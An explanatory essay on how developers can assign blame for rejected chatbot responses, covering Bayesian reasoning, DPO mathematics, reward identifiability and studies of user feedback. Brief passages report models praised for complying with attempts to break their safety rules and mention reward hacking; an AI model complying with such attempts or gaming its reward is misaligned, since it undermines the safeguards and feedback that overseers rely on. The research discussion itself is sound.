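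A positive result is strong evidence of tuberculosis whether the test came from Madison or Middleton. It is about 500 times as probable if Newman is sick as if he is healthy for a Madison test, and 198 times as probable for a Middleton test. The result is not evidence of who made the test, because it makes Madison slightly more likely if Newman is sick and Middleton more likely if he is healthy.

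Someone who assumed that Newman was healthy and that the test came from Madison would have expected a negative result. The failed prediction counts heavily against the first assumption but not against the second, and Sober reaches this conclusion without any prior. He infers that holism is false as a general claim about evidence, because evidence against a pair of assumptions can affect each one differently.

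This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that evidence can test a group of hypotheses only as a whole, but it doesn't help with the four suspects. Sober admits that likelihoods can't decide between two combinations that predict the evidence equally well. For example, someone who seems to see a printed page may be looking at a page with normal eyesight, or at a salami that an evil demon has disguised as a page. He considers such cases very much the exception in science. The lease calculation deliberately includes one, because an objection to the clause and an objection to the praise both make rejection certain. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and only the priors distinguish them.

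The deadlock would end if the developer knew that some faults lead to rejection more often than others. Suppose people reject 90% of answers whose only fault is an invented clause and 30% of those whose only fault is flattery. A rejection would then triple the odds that the fault was an invented clause rather than flattery, whatever the prior odds. To learn those rates, the developer would have to test answers with known faults, as the two companies did.

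Sober also allows for priors that rest on facts. If Newman were a random member of a population in which a known share has tuberculosis, that share would be a reasonable prior. Developers are often in this position. OpenAI's contractors, for example, recorded which InstructGPT responses contained invented facts. Such records show how common a fault is, but not how often users mind it, which is what the priors in the table describe. A developer could estimate that with a survey, which isn't possible for the prior of Newton's theory.

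Mayo goes further, calling Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which the student already knows what scientists blamed and has to find numbers that produce that answer. Swapping the numbers for *T* and *A* would put the blame on Newton's theory instead, so the calculation can't establish which division of blame the evidence supports. John Earman, himself a Bayesian, agrees that the calculation doesn't solve Duhem's problem, though he finds it an illuminating way to represent the problem. Hartmann (2024) also defends Bayesian methods but doubts that they have reconstructed the history of science well.

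Mayo distinguishes having evidence that *A* is false from lacking good evidence that it is true. Dorling's scientist had only lukewarm support for *A*, the assumption about the tides. That was a good reason not to blame Newton's theory, since nobody had ruled out an error elsewhere. But it was not evidence that *A* was false, and a posterior of 0.003 means that *A* is almost certainly false. Mayo also questions the prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory, which leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody had thought of. The "something else" entry in the lease example shows how much the probability set aside for unknown alternatives can matter.

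Her alternative is to test each suspect separately and severely. A test is severe if a claim would very probably fail it were the claim false. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and one set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted telescope mirror. The other astronomers gave weight to a detailed analysis of the data that implicated the mirror, not to Eddington's belief, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious.

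A developer can test the lease answer this way by correcting the clause and showing the tenant the new version. Looking up clause 14.3 in the lease would prove only that the citation is wrong, not that the tenant cared. Under the table's assumptions, the tenant accepts the corrected answer with probability 0.39. If the tenant accepts it, the clause was the only objection. If the tenant rejects it, the probability that the tenant objected to the clause falls from 0.58 back to its original 0.30, because some other fault must explain the second rejection and would have caused the first one too.

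Bayesians and Mayo would both recommend this experiment, but they disagree about what the developer knows before running it. For Bayesians, 0.58 is a reasonable degree of suspicion, while Mayo would say that the evidence does not yet justify blaming the clause. Her caution suits a scientist, who can leave a question open, but it is harder to follow in training, where a developer who can't test further must either discard the verdict or let it change the model. In that situation, a prior based on measured complaints is better than none, but the resulting 0.58 mostly reflects those earlier complaints and not what this tenant thought.

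### Strong priors and strong habits

The contractor's rejection reduced the developer's confidence in the answer from 0.9 to 0.31. If the developer had started at 0.99, the same rejection would have reduced it only to 0.83, and the probability that the contractor judged properly would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.16. A developer who is nearly certain that the model is good can therefore dismiss a careful critic without breaking any rule of probability.

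Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses Strevens's formula to argue that much human stubbornness might come from dividing blame by probability. Someone who strongly believes in their own ability, and is less sure that a critic is fair, should put most of the blame for bad feedback on the critic. Psychologists often attribute stubbornness instead to motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true.

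In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, volunteers played prospectors who chose between two mines and found either gold or rocks. In one condition a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents of a mine with gold, and in another a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks are better evidence of a poor mine when only the tycoon interferes, since the tycoon never puts them there. The volunteers learned more from bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit, although they also had a general bias towards optimism. People evidently consider the source of feedback when deciding how much to learn from it.

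This protection holds only if whatever replaces the discarded auxiliary makes the awkward evidence nearly certain. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories meet this condition because people expect few causes and expect those causes to work reliably. For instance, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The careless tenant who rejects only one answer in five doesn't meet this condition, which is why the developer's confidence fell further in that version. Gershman accepts that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and says it is unresolved whether people really reason this way.

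A language model also comes to feedback with strong habits, from its earlier training on text. It needn't hold any opinion about why tenants reject answers for those habits to matter. Rearranging the DPO formula for the score of a response gives the model that best balances high scores against drift from the reference model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

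This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the reference model's probability for a response in place of the prior and the exponential of the response's score in place of the likelihood.

Suppose that, when tenants ask about notice periods, the reference model invents a clause 70% of the time, cites none 25% of the time and cites the right one 5% of the time. Rejections then lower the score of invented clauses enough to divide their weight by ten, and leave the other scores unchanged. In the ideal result, the model invents a clause 19% of the time, cites none 68% of the time and cites the right one 14% of the time. Answers without a citation are still five times as common as correct citations, so they gained most of the probability that invented clauses lost.

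Actual training only approximates this ideal, and the approximation can be poor. But even perfect training on these scores would mostly teach the model to stop citing clauses. To make the model cite correctly more often than it omits the citation, feedback would have to score correct citations higher than omissions, which a thumbs-down on an invented clause doesn't do.

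## What many rejections can and cannot pin down

When one tenant rejects the lease answer, the developer's guess about the cause rests mostly on earlier complaints. A widely used chatbot collects millions of verdicts, but even that many can't replace all the guesswork. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Rejections of whole responses identify only some of what a developer wants to know, though some of what they leave undetermined doesn't affect how the trained model behaves.

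### Two faults that always occur together

Suppose flattery costs a response *a* points and an invented citation costs it *b* points. Suppose also that the chatbot always commits both faults or neither, so that every comparison sets a response with both against a clean one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the clean response wins with probability σ(*a* + *b*). If it wins 88% of a million comparisons, then *a* + *b* is 2. Nothing in the data fixes *a* or *b* separately, and every row of this table fits equally well:

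| Cost of flattery, *a* | Cost of invention, *b* | Clean response beats one with both faults | Plain response beats a flattering one when both cite correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In the first row people don't mind invented citations at all, and in the last they enjoy flattery. Another million comparisons of the same kind would not rule out either row, but comparisons in which only the flattery varies would do so quickly. If the response without flattery wins 62% of those, *a* is 0.5 and *b* must be 1.5.

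If people mind the two faults together more than the sum of each alone, the developer has a third number to estimate and also needs comparisons in which only the citation varies. With ten features, any combination of which might matter, the developer has 1,023 numbers to estimate.

Real faults rarely coincide perfectly, but their penalties are nearly as hard to separate when the faults almost always occur together. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons involve both faults and 100 vary only the flattery. The developer can then estimate the combined penalty to within about ±0.06, but can place the penalty for flattery only between 0.1 and 0.9.

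Training produces some split even when the data don't determine one. A method that keeps the squares of the penalties small would set both to 1, regardless of the tenants' views. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes such a choice explicit. Its method uses comparisons to correct a scoring rule that a person wrote by hand. When the rule ranks two runs wrongly, either raising the better run's score or lowering the worse run's score would fix the ranking. The method favours lowering, because handwritten rules tend to give too high a score to behaviour their designers didn't foresee. On the paper's benchmarks, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning from scratch, so a good assumption can make up for missing data. Experiments that deliberately make flattery and invention coincide could show which assumption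 a language model's training favours.

### Labels on bags

Computer scientists study a similar problem with absolute verdicts, called multiple-instance learning. The data come in bags of items, and only the bags have labels. In the basic version, a positive label means at least one item in the bag is positive, and a negative label means none is. For example, if a bunch of keys opens a door, at least one of the keys fits, and if it doesn't, none of them do.

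Suppose each response is a bag, its passages are the items, and "positive" means objectionable. A thumbs-up then means that none of the passages is objectionable, while a thumbs-down only makes each one more likely to be. If tenants accept an answer with the praise and the notice period but reject one that adds the invented clause, the clause is to blame. We can't identify the missing fee this way, because it isn't a passage in the response. We also can't tell whether the praise or the clause is objectionable if they always appear together.

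Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied the idea to simulated agents, treating whole runs as bags and single steps as items. A program labelled each run with its exact total reward, which is far more informative than a thumbs-down. In one task, the agent had to collect a key before a treasure earned it any reward, so the value of a step depended on earlier steps, just as the value of a passage depends on any other passage it conflicts with.

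| Model | Error on totals | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step by itself | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Has a memory, predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Has a memory, scores each step and adds the scores | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The two models with a memory predicted totals about equally well, but one was ten times worse at predicting the rewards for single steps. Early and colleagues computed that model's step scores only after training, by subtracting successive predictions of the total. They could measure the difference because they had defined the true step rewards. A developer who has only thumbs-down clicks can check only the predictions for whole responses, and might well choose the model that assigns blame to the wrong steps.

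### When a total is as good as a score for every step

Outcome supervision is feedback on a finished result, and process supervision is feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, process supervision needs only modestly less data than outcome supervision.

Their theorem concerns a developer who has *N* runs from an old model, each with its total reward, and wants to predict how well a new model would do. The developer looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the prediction is at most a constant times

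$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in a run and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all actions in all situations, of how often the new model takes an action to how often the old model took it. The old model must already have done, reasonably often, everything the new model does at any single step.

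The result is surprising because errors can cancel. A reward function might overrate the start of a run, underrate its end by the same amount, and still get the total right. But when many runs pass through the same situation, the same start is followed by different ends. One error in the start can't cancel different errors in the ends, so if the totals are accurate, the error must be nearly the same for every start that leads to that situation and nearly the same for every end that follows it.

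Recurring situations also make coverage much easier to achieve. For example, a route might have 20 junctions in a row, each with two roads that meet again at the next junction. The old model picks roads at random and the new one always turns left. At each junction the new model turns left twice as often as the old one, so *C* is 2. If coverage had to hold for whole routes, the ratio would be 2²⁰, or about a million.

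Text has no such junctions, because a language model's situation at each step is everything written so far, and two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models that write token by token, step coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. If a new model makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 145 times as likely. At 10,000 tokens, the factor has 44 digits. Human rejections of long responses therefore don't meet the condition in any useful sense, unless the new model hardly differs from the old one.

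A developer could restore the junctions by describing situations more coarsely, for example as "has given the notice period but cited nothing yet". Many texts fit that description, so coverage improves. But this works only if the description includes everything that affects how people judge the rest of the response. For a tenant who tolerates praise beside a real citation, the description must record the praise, and developers don't know in advance what to record for each tenant.

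The guarantee also weakens as runs get longer. To keep the error fixed, *N* may have to grow with the cube of *H*, so runs with ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many verdicts. The version for preference pairs adds a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores, because when one response nearly always wins, the verdicts give little information about how much better it is.

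Jia and colleagues suggest that weak algorithms are the likelier explanation where step feedback has worked better in practice. That inference is reasonable for games and robots, where situations recur. Their own coverage condition weakens it for long texts, where experiments with human step labels are better evidence.

### Many ways to split the same score

Suppose the developer had every verdict imaginable and knew the exact score of every response. The scores of the individual tokens would still be open. Let *s* be the text so far, *s*′ the text after the next token, and Φ any function that assigns a number to a text and gives zero to finished responses. Replace the reward *r* for each token by

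$$r' = r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential-based shaping. When the rewards of a response are added up, each intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only −Φ(prompt). That amount is the same for every response to the prompt, so no comparison changes. The lease answer shows what can happen to the blame:

| Passage | First split | Second split |
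|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Notice period | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Invented clause | −1.5 | 0 |
| Real clause in its place | 0 | +1.5 |

Under either split, the answer totals −1.0 with the invented clause and 0.5 with a real one, so a model that takes future rewards into account gains 1.5 by citing the real clause. The second split subtracts reward from the praise because an invention may follow, then adds it back if the model cites a real clause. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which behaviour is best, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that for language models it also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Methods such as *RED* (2024), which spreads the reward for a whole response over its tokens, rely on this freedom to redistribute reward.

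*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons of complete runs determine the reward function except for shaping and the rewards of steps that no run can reach. Comparisons of fragments, including comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Perfectly consistent judges would reveal only how responses rank, but noisy choices also reveal how far apart they are, because a response that wins 88% of the time is evidently better by a wider margin than one that wins 62%.

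So the split doesn't matter for finding the best model, but it matters to anyone who reads token scores as an explanation. DPO yields one split, in which a token's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the token has become since training began. To test it, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The altered words stood out in the trained model's scores. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative example that calls for a larger study.

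Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, concede that token credit is not unique and adopt DPO's split as a convention. They also found that only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% by credit early in training were still there at the end. Weighting tokens by credit raised one model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 41% to 51%, but its score on another, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Neither result shows whether the credited tokens were the ones people cared about.

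*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an assumption that would settle the matter: each token of the chosen response is better than the token at the same position in the rejected one. In the lease answer, this would treat the correct "two months" as worse than whatever words appear at the same position in the chosen response.

### Whether people judge results or decisions

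All these results assume that a verdict reflects the sum of the rewards in what the person saw. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people respond instead to regret, which is how far the decisions fell short of the best available. In their example, an agent loses one point at every step, and two clips of two steps each both total −2. The first clip shows the best possible moves and has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent's moves also leave it in a worse position. The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely pick the first.

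An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proves that the reward function is identifiable if people judge clips by regret. It is not always identifiable if they judge by summed reward. For instance, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can make an agent take longer to finish. In the experiments of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding pairs of clips that reduce this problem led to near-optimal behaviour more often. For a chatbot, the constant would be a bonus for every extra token, and comparing responses of different lengths would reveal it.

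The dispute mostly disappears for complete answers to a single question. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both runs start in the same situation and reach an end, and the result of each action isn't random. Two finished answers to the tenant's question meet all three conditions. Each answer's regret is the best achievable score minus its own score, so the best achievable score cancels when the two regrets are compared.

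The same problem arises in conversations. Suppose the chatbot first asks which country the flat is in, and the tenant rates that reply. The question is worth nothing if the tenant judges it by what it delivers, but it may be the best possible move if the tenant judges it by regret, because the law differs between countries. A developer who doesn't know which standard the tenant used can't tell whether a thumbs-down means that the question was a bad idea or only that it wasn't yet an answer.

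### What more data would settle

For finished answers to single questions, the ambiguities sort as follows:

| What is unknown | Do more whole-response comparisons settle it? | Can it change which behaviour is best? |
|---|---|---|
| The general level of scores for a prompt | No | No |
| How shaping divides a score among tokens | No | No |
| A constant bonus for every token | Yes, if lengths vary | Yes |
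| The separate costs of two faults | Only if each sometimes occurs without the other | Yes |
| The scores of responses unlike any that people compared | No | Yes |

The last two rows are the hard cases, and more traffic helps little with either, because users see only the responses the chatbot tends to write. If it flatters users whenever it invents a citation, additional tenants will still see the two faults together. Skalse and colleagues note that when a model later reaches situations very different from those in its data, the learned rewards there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. To separate the faults, the developer has to produce responses that the chatbot wouldn't write by itself, such as a flattering answer with a real citation, or ask the tenants what they objected to.

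## What people mean when they reject a response

Asking the tenant what was wrong with the lease answer would help only if the tenant had a particular complaint and could describe it accurately. Interviews, conversation logs and experiments suggest that people often do have a particular complaint, but leave much of it unsaid and sometimes give reasons that can't be the real ones.

### Silence, clicks and complaints

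Most users give no feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which only about 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any, and some of that was as brief as "wrong". Users rarely click feedback buttons either. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a website where a language model reviews scientific papers, and users voted on just 2.5% of its 27,587 comments. They could also mark a comment as resolved, which they did for 4.9% of all comments but for 41% of those they had voted down. Some users evidently clicked "resolve" to dismiss a comment they disagreed with, while others meant that they had fixed the problem.

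Users who express strong feelings don't necessarily identify a fault either. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers 372 software developers' conversations with a coding assistant, gives "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" as an example of an extremely negative message.

Feedback looks much more common under a broader definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. These came from WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agree to share their conversations, and LMSYS, a site where people compare models. A message counted as feedback if it praised the response, called it wrong, corrected it, asked for missing information or merely rephrased the request. More than half of the labelled messages counted as feedback, and most of that feedback was negative. That share may be too high, because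 the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, and because a user who rephrases a request may be correcting their own unclear question.

Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that in LMSYS, many of the requests that led to positive feedback were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Those users were applying a definite standard, but the developer would not want to train the model on it.

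### Private reactions

Chat logs leave out what users think but don't type. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks they chose themselves and privately noted their reactions to the responses. About 72% of the reactions were approving, 3% partly satisfied and 24% dissatisfied. Nearly half of the dissatisfied reactions were about the relevance of the content, and the rest were split about evenly between its presentation and its scope.

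People who write down a reaction can therefore usually name at least the kind of fault they found. They may not have had it clearly in mind beforehand, because expecting to record a thought can sharpen it, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The notes also can't capture unconscious judgements.

Users kept much of their reaction from the chatbot. One person planning a trip privately thought that a checklist was generic and ignored the conference they were attending, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. A language model rated how well users' next messages covered their private reactions, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. Users' private notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in their messages from the same conversations. Three leading models of early 2026 tried to infer the reactions from the conversations,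 but their guesses averaged only 2.54 for similarity to what users had written in their notes.

A person may also reject a response without seeing its worst fault. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses and found that readers were more likely to leave the rejected one unfinished. If the tenant stops reading at the opening praise, the invented clause can't have caused the rejection, but training will penalize both the praise and the clause.

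### Putting a fault into words

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about conversations with chatbots that had gone wrong. From the accounts of the 11 who used chatbots for complex work, they derived four barriers to good feedback:

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Gives up or starts again |
| Verifiability | Makes claims that are hard to check | Accepts them without checking |
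| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Struggles to say what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Provides too much or too little | Replies with something like "try again" |

The communication barrier is the most relevant to credit assignment. One participant said that explaining why a response is wrong "is hard", and another knew what they wanted but lacked "the right adjectives". Some of the five less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. Such interviews reveal difficulties that wouldn't appear in logs, but 16 people's recollections can't show how common they are.

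The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot that lets users highlight and comment on passages, compare versions, and answer questions that help them refine a vague complaint. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT, in random order.

| Users' feedback | With ChatGPT | With FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
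| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in clarity. Participants thought FeedbackGPT had helped them express themselves, but they still wrote messages such as "Need one more version". They found that using it took more effort, and they rated the finished texts about the same. The tools helped people say where a change was needed and what it should be. The experiment didn't test whether these comments identified the real cause of their dissatisfaction, or whether a model trained on them would improve.

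### How much a complaint is worth

Liu and colleagues used users' complaints to train models. They took responses that had drawn negative feedback and had a stronger model write replacements, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the replacements. Including the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. In one case the MT-Bench score rose from 5.8 to 6.3 while the WildBench score fell from 52 to 32. One explanation they suggest is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the explicit instructions less closely.

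Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results come from poor evaluation, not poor feedback. They planted an error in each of 500 good responses, in four different ways, and asked two models to repair the flawed responses. Simulated users gave feedback of varying detail. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

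| What the simulated user said | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A bare "wrong" gave each model only about a third of the benefit of a full correction. This is a useful estimate of what a thumbs-down loses, but the real loss is probably larger. A capable model can often find errors like the planted ones once it knows to look, whereas rereading would not reveal that this tenant dislikes praise. The models were also repairing single responses, not learning from many.

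In a test on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are rougher, because the language model's judgments of success agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Before this test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had another model discard complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, which removed about half. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe might complain that it should have been vegan. The complaint accurately describes what that person wanted, but a model trained on it would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone.

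Language models used as judges often missed the improvements. In cases where only the larger model's feedback-based revision had fixed the real user's complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. This could explain why earlier evaluations undervalued feedback, but it doesn't fully account for the mixed training results, because Liu and colleagues used the same judge and instructions on both benchmarks, and complaints helped on one and hurt on the other.

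Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had more consistent success with *DRIFT*. They started from about 11,000 real responses that GPT-4 had labelled as leaving users dissatisfied. For each one, the model in training wrote a new response after seeing the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO then trained the model to prefer the new response to the original. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7, and its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 38% to 47%.

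Real dissatisfaction can therefore be useful for training, but the gains don't show that the model learned what annoyed the users. ChatGPT wrote the rejected responses and the model in training wrote the chosen ones, so the two also differed in style and many other ways.

Jin and colleagues compared private notes with public messages as guides for rewriting bad responses. A small model won 47.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark when trained on rewrites guided by the notes, and 44.0% when trained on rewrites guided by the messages. The notes also revealed twice as many bad responses, so some of that gain may have come from having more examples.

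### Reasons that people make up

People can give a clear reason that had nothing to do with their choice. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They described differences in the stockings instead.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar test on 50 people who were comparing chatbot responses. On four of 20 trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. They pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet,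 when it was shown as their selection.

The experiment shows that a detailed, confident reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice, so a developer can't treat tenants' explanations as a record of the true fault. It doesn't show that people's ordinary explanations are false. Many of the choices may have been close, some participants may have noticed the switch without mentioning it, and some justifications matched the response the person had originally chosen. Participants also explained why they liked a response, not what was wrong with the one they rejected.

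Raters also mistake one quality for another. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that varying the assertiveness of models' responses changed how many factual errors people perceived, so a rater who reports a factual error may be reacting partly to the tone. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive as a result. However, the experiment concerns the errors people report, and a rater might notice an error without rejecting the response because of it.

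### Messages, manners and missing knowledge

People may also mean something different by a rejection than training assumes. Reinforcement learning treats a punishment as something the learner will try to avoid. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with the view that a punishment is a message the learner has to interpret. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested both views in two experiments in which people trained virtual animals. Their feedback was more consistent with telling the learner whether an action was right than with expecting it to maximize its reward. *Punishment*, a study of how people influence each other, found that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that does, provided it conveys a message.

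If chatbot users think this way, the tenant might think a thumbs-down is enough because the invented clause seems too obvious to mention. Standard training methods don't infer what the tenant meant. These experiments make this account of the tenant plausible but don't confirm it, because training a virtual animal is far simpler than judging a text with several faults.

Politeness can hide a rejection. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models learned every night from their day's work. In a simulated online shop with simulated customers, a separate model read the customers' reactions to decide which attempts were worth learning from. It mistook polite farewells such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of the five shopping models that relied on it almost stopped completing purchases. A later version first checked whether a reaction was a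 clear verdict on the result. It misread 1% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 16%. Four of the five models that used it did well for two weeks, but their performance then declined.

Interpreting customers' reactions correctly didn't help when the customers lacked the relevant knowledge. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking or order. Failures made up 80% of the conversations that the agents learned from, and customers often sincerely thanked the agent for them. Other models and Kongsilp's design determined how these customers behaved, so the runs don't show how often real people do the same. But the same problem would arise with any tenant who hasn't read the lease, who might thank the chatbot for citing clause 14.3 without knowing whether the citation was correct.

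## How training treats the tokens of a rejected response

Even when a tenant has read the lease and rejects the answer for a good reason, the model's developer learns only that the tenant rejected the answer as a whole. DPO makes the rejected answer less likely relative to the preferred one by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, including those that state the correct notice period.

### Equal weights, unequal effects

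Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the rejected response's score in the DPO loss is a sum over tokens:

$$s_l = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, *y*_{l,t} is the token at position *t*, and *y*_{l,<t} is the text before it. The chosen response's score has the same form. To reduce the loss on one pair, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

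$$\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid \ldots) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid \ldots)\Big]$$

Each ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction that raises one token's probability fastest, and the dots stand for the prompt and the text before that token. The factor outside the brackets is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but it is the same for every token in a pair. Inside the brackets, every token in the chosen response has a weight of +1, and every token in the rejected response has a weight of −1. In the rejected lease answer, the tokens in "two months" therefore get the same weight as those in "clause 14.3".

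If the rejected answer has 200 tokens and the tenant objected only to the six that cite the invented clause, the other 194 tokens carry 97% of the weight. However, tokens with the same weight don't all have the same effect on training.

If the chosen answer opens with the same 120 tokens, those tokens appear in both sums with identical contexts and opposite signs, so they cancel exactly. That leaves 80 rejected tokens, and the six faulty ones now account for 7.5% of the weight. Tokens stop cancelling exactly at the first difference between the two answers, because after that even the same word follows different text.

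The same weight also has a larger effect on some tokens than on others. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each possible next token. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) show that the gradient of a token with probability *p* with respect to these scores has a total size of 2(1 − *p*), half on the token's own score and half spread over its competitors' scores. Training therefore changes the scores a lot when the model gave the token a low probability, and hardly at all when it was sure of the token.

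Suppose the model gave each sound token a probability of 0.95 and each token of the invented clause a probability of 0.40. After cancellation, the 74 sound tokens contribute 74 × 0.1 = 7.4 to the total push, and the six tokens of the clause contribute 6 × 1.2 = 7.2. The clause therefore receives almost half of the total push, although it has less than a tenth of the weight.

This helps only when the model gave the faulty tokens a low probability. If it gave the invented clause's tokens probabilities as high as the rest, the clause's share drops back to 7.5%. The push at the output also doesn't determine the full effect of training, because all tokens depend on the same parameters, and a change aimed at one token can shift the probabilities of others.

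### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the gap widens and the loss still falls. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) named this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes.

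"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) reports that, in its simplest experiment, training a model to prefer the answer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No", and the probability they lose goes to other words.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests more often. The researchers had models write two responses to each request, and preferred refusals to compliant answers. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs contained two refusals, and making one refusal less likely than another made refusals in general less likely. The researchers then measured how similarly the model represented the chosen and rejected responses in each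 pair. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented the drop in refusals.

Pairs that differ only in the invented clause would best show whether tenants mind it, but DPO is most prone to displacement on pairs that differ in only a few tokens. A developer could use such pairs to diagnose the fault and train on other pairs. The developer could also do as some researchers do and add a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response.

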